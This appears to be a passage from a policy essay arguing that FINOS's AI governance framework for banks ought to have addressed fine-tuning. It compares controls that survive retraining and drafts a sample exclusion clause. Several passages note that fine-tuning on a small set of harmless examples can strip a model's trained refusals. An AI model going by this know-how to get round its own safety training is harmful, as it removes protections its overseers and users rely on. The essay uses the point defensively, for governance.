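Most organisations probably start with unmodified models. The few available figures are consistent with this, since Microsoft's "hundreds of customers" with tuned versions of GPT-4o were a small share of its client organisations. FINOS didn't cite this pattern as a reason for leaving out fine-tuning, but its project description predicts that applications will increasingly rely on models hosted elsewhere. It is a sensible reason to write about unmodified models first, but that doesn't help the customers of a bank that does fine-tune.

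Fine-tuning also creates a lot of extra work. The bank needs permission to use its customers' letters, a record of the training run, and tests of the model from before and after training. A group could reasonably postpone detailed advice on this work, but it could tell banks in one sentence to get approval before they train a model.

There is also no agreed measure of when a modified model has changed enough to matter. The EU's one-third threshold is not based on behaviour, and Pacchiardi and colleagues set no cut-off for their capability profiles. A first draft could hardly have solved this, but a bank can avoid the problem by applying its rule to all further training. It would need a measure only if it wanted to exempt small changes, which would be risky because full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals.

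Disputes over the term "open source" are a weaker explanation. Columbro told CIO Dive in 2024 that "nobody knows what open-source AI means", and that some people used the term too loosely. He described this as a problem for the group but didn't give it as a reason for leaving out fine-tuning. The dispute matters for licences, but a bank can fine-tune a model without settling it. It can fine-tune a closed model through the provider's service, and for an open-weight model it only has to check whether it can download the weights and what the licence allows.

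In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published 12 non-binding practices for AI (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*). In its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, FINOS asked the Board to distinguish open-source AI from open-weight models, because weights alone don't give users the training code, the data or the rights that come with open-source software.

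The same response suggests that a focus on agents has kept fine-tuning off the list since 2024. In it, FINOS calls agents "the urgent frontier" and doesn't mention fine-tuning. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026), a report from FINOS and its parent, the Linux Foundation, likewise describes traditional risk frameworks as unequipped for how fast companies are deploying agents.

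FINOS's decision to put agents first was defensible. An agent with too much access can move money, while our bank's model only drafts letters that a person then checks. And if OpenAI is right that fewer customers need fine-tuning, the subject may affect a shrinking share of banks. But giving agents priority explains only why FINOS hasn't written a full chapter on fine-tuning, not why the draft's scope came without a short warning.

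### How people read an omission

A bank that finds nothing about fine-tuning in a framework may conclude that it can go ahead. Suppose our bank approves its drafting tool using the 2024 draft, with every control in place. In the spring, an engineer fine-tunes the model. The checklist has no item for this, so nobody reopens the approval, and the committee's records still list the tool as compliant with the framework.

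The reaction to the US guidance shows how easily this can happen. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, reports that most commentary took the exclusion of generative AI as a sign that regulators were stepping back. It argues that this is a mistake, because regulators still expect banks to control the tools the guidance leaves out. Another American Banker article concludes that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many of their AI concerns themselves.

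One writer's impression of the commentary is weak evidence. But the US regulators named what they excluded, gave a reason, and told banks what to do instead. If people misread even that exclusion, they are more likely to misread a framework that describes only the design it covers.

Some banks will make the opposite mistake and treat anything outside the framework as forbidden. A cautious compliance officer might block a well-tested adapter while a less cautious officer at another bank approves an untested one, and both could believe they were following FINOS.

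### Controls that assume a tested model

Leaving out fine-tuning weakens some of version 3's controls more than others. Some use separate software to limit what the model can reach or to check what it writes. Fine-tuning mostly leaves these intact because they don't depend on the model's refusals. Others rely on a test result from before the fine-tuning, which may no longer hold.

| Control in version 3 | What it does | After the bank fine-tunes the model |
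|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for agents | Other software restricts which tools and data an agent can use | Still works |
| AI firewall | Checks requests and answers, for example to hide account numbers | Still catches account numbers, but would probably miss a polite letter that wrongly denies a refund |
| Acceptance testing | Users and risk staff test the system before it goes live | Works only if they repeat the tests |
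| Version pinning | Keeps the bank on one fixed version of a model | Fixes the base model, but not the adapter on top |
| Supplier contracts | Require the supplier to announce changes to the model | Cover the supplier's changes, not the bank's |

FINOS makes this difference clear for agents when it warns that a policy found only in an agent's prompt is "guidance, not enforcement". A refusal that the developer trained into the weights is also a weak safeguard if a later user can train it away. A bank that had to fine-tune without further advice would do best to rely on the controls outside the model.

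The version-pinning control could cover fine-tuning with very little rewriting. FINOS already tells banks to test any new version for performance, bias and security before it replaces the old one, to keep the ability to roll back, and to record which version produced each output. Most of this advice would apply to fine-tuning if FINOS stated that a bank's own tuned model counts as a new version. The bank would still have to test whether the tuned model has stopped refusing requests it should refuse, and whether it has memorised details from the tuning data. The contract control already includes the question of who owns a custom model built with a supplier's tools, and FINOS could also add the question of who tests it.

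### Why a gap can last

Organisations that build on a framework can inherit its omissions. FINOS wants cloud companies to show once that they meet a common set of controls, so that their customers can rely on the result. Its slogan is "attest once, inherit everywhere". But a cloud company can't attest to the behaviour of an adapter that our bank will train next month. If the shared controls don't mention fine-tuning, a bank could inherit a pass on every shared control and still have an untested model.

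Automatic checks could also miss fine-tuning. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, FINOS says that live systems often drift from the design a bank approved. It recommends writing designs in a form that software can compare with the live system. This comparison would catch an engineer who connected the drafting tool to the payments system, but it might miss one who fine-tuned the model, because the tool would still have the same parts and connections. To detect fine-tuning, the approved design would also have to record the exact version of the weights.

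A project's volunteers also influence what it adds next. Tetrate, which sells infrastructure for AI systems, contributed material on agents. Anyone can propose changes to an open project, so a group with an interest in fine-tuning could have done the same. But the banks most likely to need advice on fine-tuning are those that don't yet know it is risky, so they have no reason to ask for it.

### The case for including it from the start

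The best argument for covering fine-tuning in a first version is that fine-tuning can undermine the rest of the framework. Unlike RAG, which changes the information a model receives, fine-tuning changes the model that the bank tested. A short warning would also reach banks before they had built anything, when it is easiest to choose a different method.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in May 2024, four months before the FINOS draft, is broader and covers nine areas, from accountability to incident reporting. It discusses fine-tuning mainly as a way to make a model safer, for example by training it on human feedback. Developers do train models to refuse requests this way, but a bank also needs to know that its own fine-tuning can undo those refusals. A framework that mentions fine-tuning may therefore still leave out this risk.

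The Monetary Authority of Singapore's later draft guidelines were more useful on this point. They left each institution to decide when fine-tuning needed new validation, so a bank couldn't overlook the question, though it could still decide badly.

A framework can also include a subject without making every reader deal with it immediately. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes a framework with 230 control objectives, grouped by how far along an institution is in adopting AI. Such a framework could put controls for fine-tuning in a later group. A bank that only uses prompts could skip them for now but would know they existed and when it would need them.

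Broad coverage has drawbacks. A small bank may give up on a list of 230 objectives, or fill it in without much thought. Definitions can also leave people out by accident, as the Cloud Security Alliance's definition of a model provider may leave out our bank.

FINOS was therefore right to leave detailed advice on fine-tuning out of its 2024 draft, but it should have warned readers about the omission. By October 2026, the case for leaving it out was much weaker. FINOS had shown that it could add a new design to the framework when it added agents, and US banks could no longer rely on model-risk guidance. The remaining arguments were that demand was low and other work was more urgent.

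### What a sound exclusion would say

Our bank may have good reasons to leave fine-tuning out of the first version of its own framework. It might have no test set yet, or nobody who knows how to train a model. The exclusion then needs a clear boundary, a rule for anyone who wants to cross it, and a date for looking at it again. The bank could write:

> This framework covers language models as their original developers released them. It does not cover a model that anyone has trained further since, including by adding an adapter, whether the bank, a supplier or a hosted service did the training. Nobody may use the bank's data for such training, or the resulting model in the bank's work, without written approval from the risk committee. The committee must approve the data and purpose before training starts, and the test results before staff use the model. The committee will review this exclusion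 by 30 June 2027, or earlier if a team asks to fine-tune a model, a supplier reports that it has fine-tuned one the bank uses, or a regulator changes the rules on models. If the committee misses the date, it may not approve any further training until it has completed the review.

The boundary refers to further training because the meaning of "fine-tuning" is too easy to dispute. An engineer could point out that an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and conclude that the exclusion doesn't apply. The clause includes the words "as their original developers released them" because nearly every chat model has already had safety training. Without those words, it would exclude almost everything the bank uses.

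| Event | Does the exclusion apply? | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rewrite the system prompt | No | Follows the framework's normal rules for changes |
| Staff add a new fee table to the document store | No | Follows the same rules |
| An engineer trains an adapter on 500 complaint files | Yes | Gets approval before training and again before use |
| A software company fine-tunes the model in a tool it sells to the bank | Yes | Gets approval before staff use the new version |
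| The original developer releases a new version | No | Tests the new version before switching |

Rules on fine-tuning are hardest to enforce when the supplier does the training, because the bank may never hear about it. The bank could ask in its contracts whether anyone has trained the model since its original developer released it. It should also require the supplier to report any later training before the new version goes live. For models on its own machines, the bank can compare the hash of the weights with the developer's published hash and search for adapter files. For hosted models, it can check its account for training jobs.

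The bank must either ban fine-tuning outright or send each request to the committee. A ban is easier to follow and suits a bank that has no way to test a tuned model. But it could tempt teams to train one in secret, or to buy a finished tool without asking how the supplier made it. Our bank already has 20,000 files and a purpose in mind, so sending requests to the committee is the better choice if the committee can get expert advice.

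Approval has to come before training as well as before use. By the time the committee sees test results, the customers' letters have already influenced the weights, and on a hosted service the bank has also sent those letters to another company. Refusing to release the model would then protect customers from bad letters but would not undo the use of their data.

The US regulators met most of these conditions when they excluded generative AI. They named what they were leaving out and told banks to use their own governance in the meantime. As a next step, they promised only to ask for public comments "in the near future", and FINOS's October 2026 version still describes that request as forthcoming. A fixed date would at least make any delay clear.

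The bank needs events that trigger a review as well as a review date, because the reason for an exclusion can disappear between scheduled reviews. A US bank that left fine-tuning out because the 2011 guidance covered it would have lost that reason on 17 April 2026. If its next review was in December, it would not have noticed for eight months unless someone had the job of watching for such changes. The clause should therefore name the person responsible for watching for them.

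If FINOS had scheduled a review for one year after its first draft, the review would have fallen on 1 October 2025, three weeks before FINOS announced the version that added agents. FINOS could still have decided agents were more urgent, but it would have had to say so and tell banks what to do about fine-tuning until the next review.
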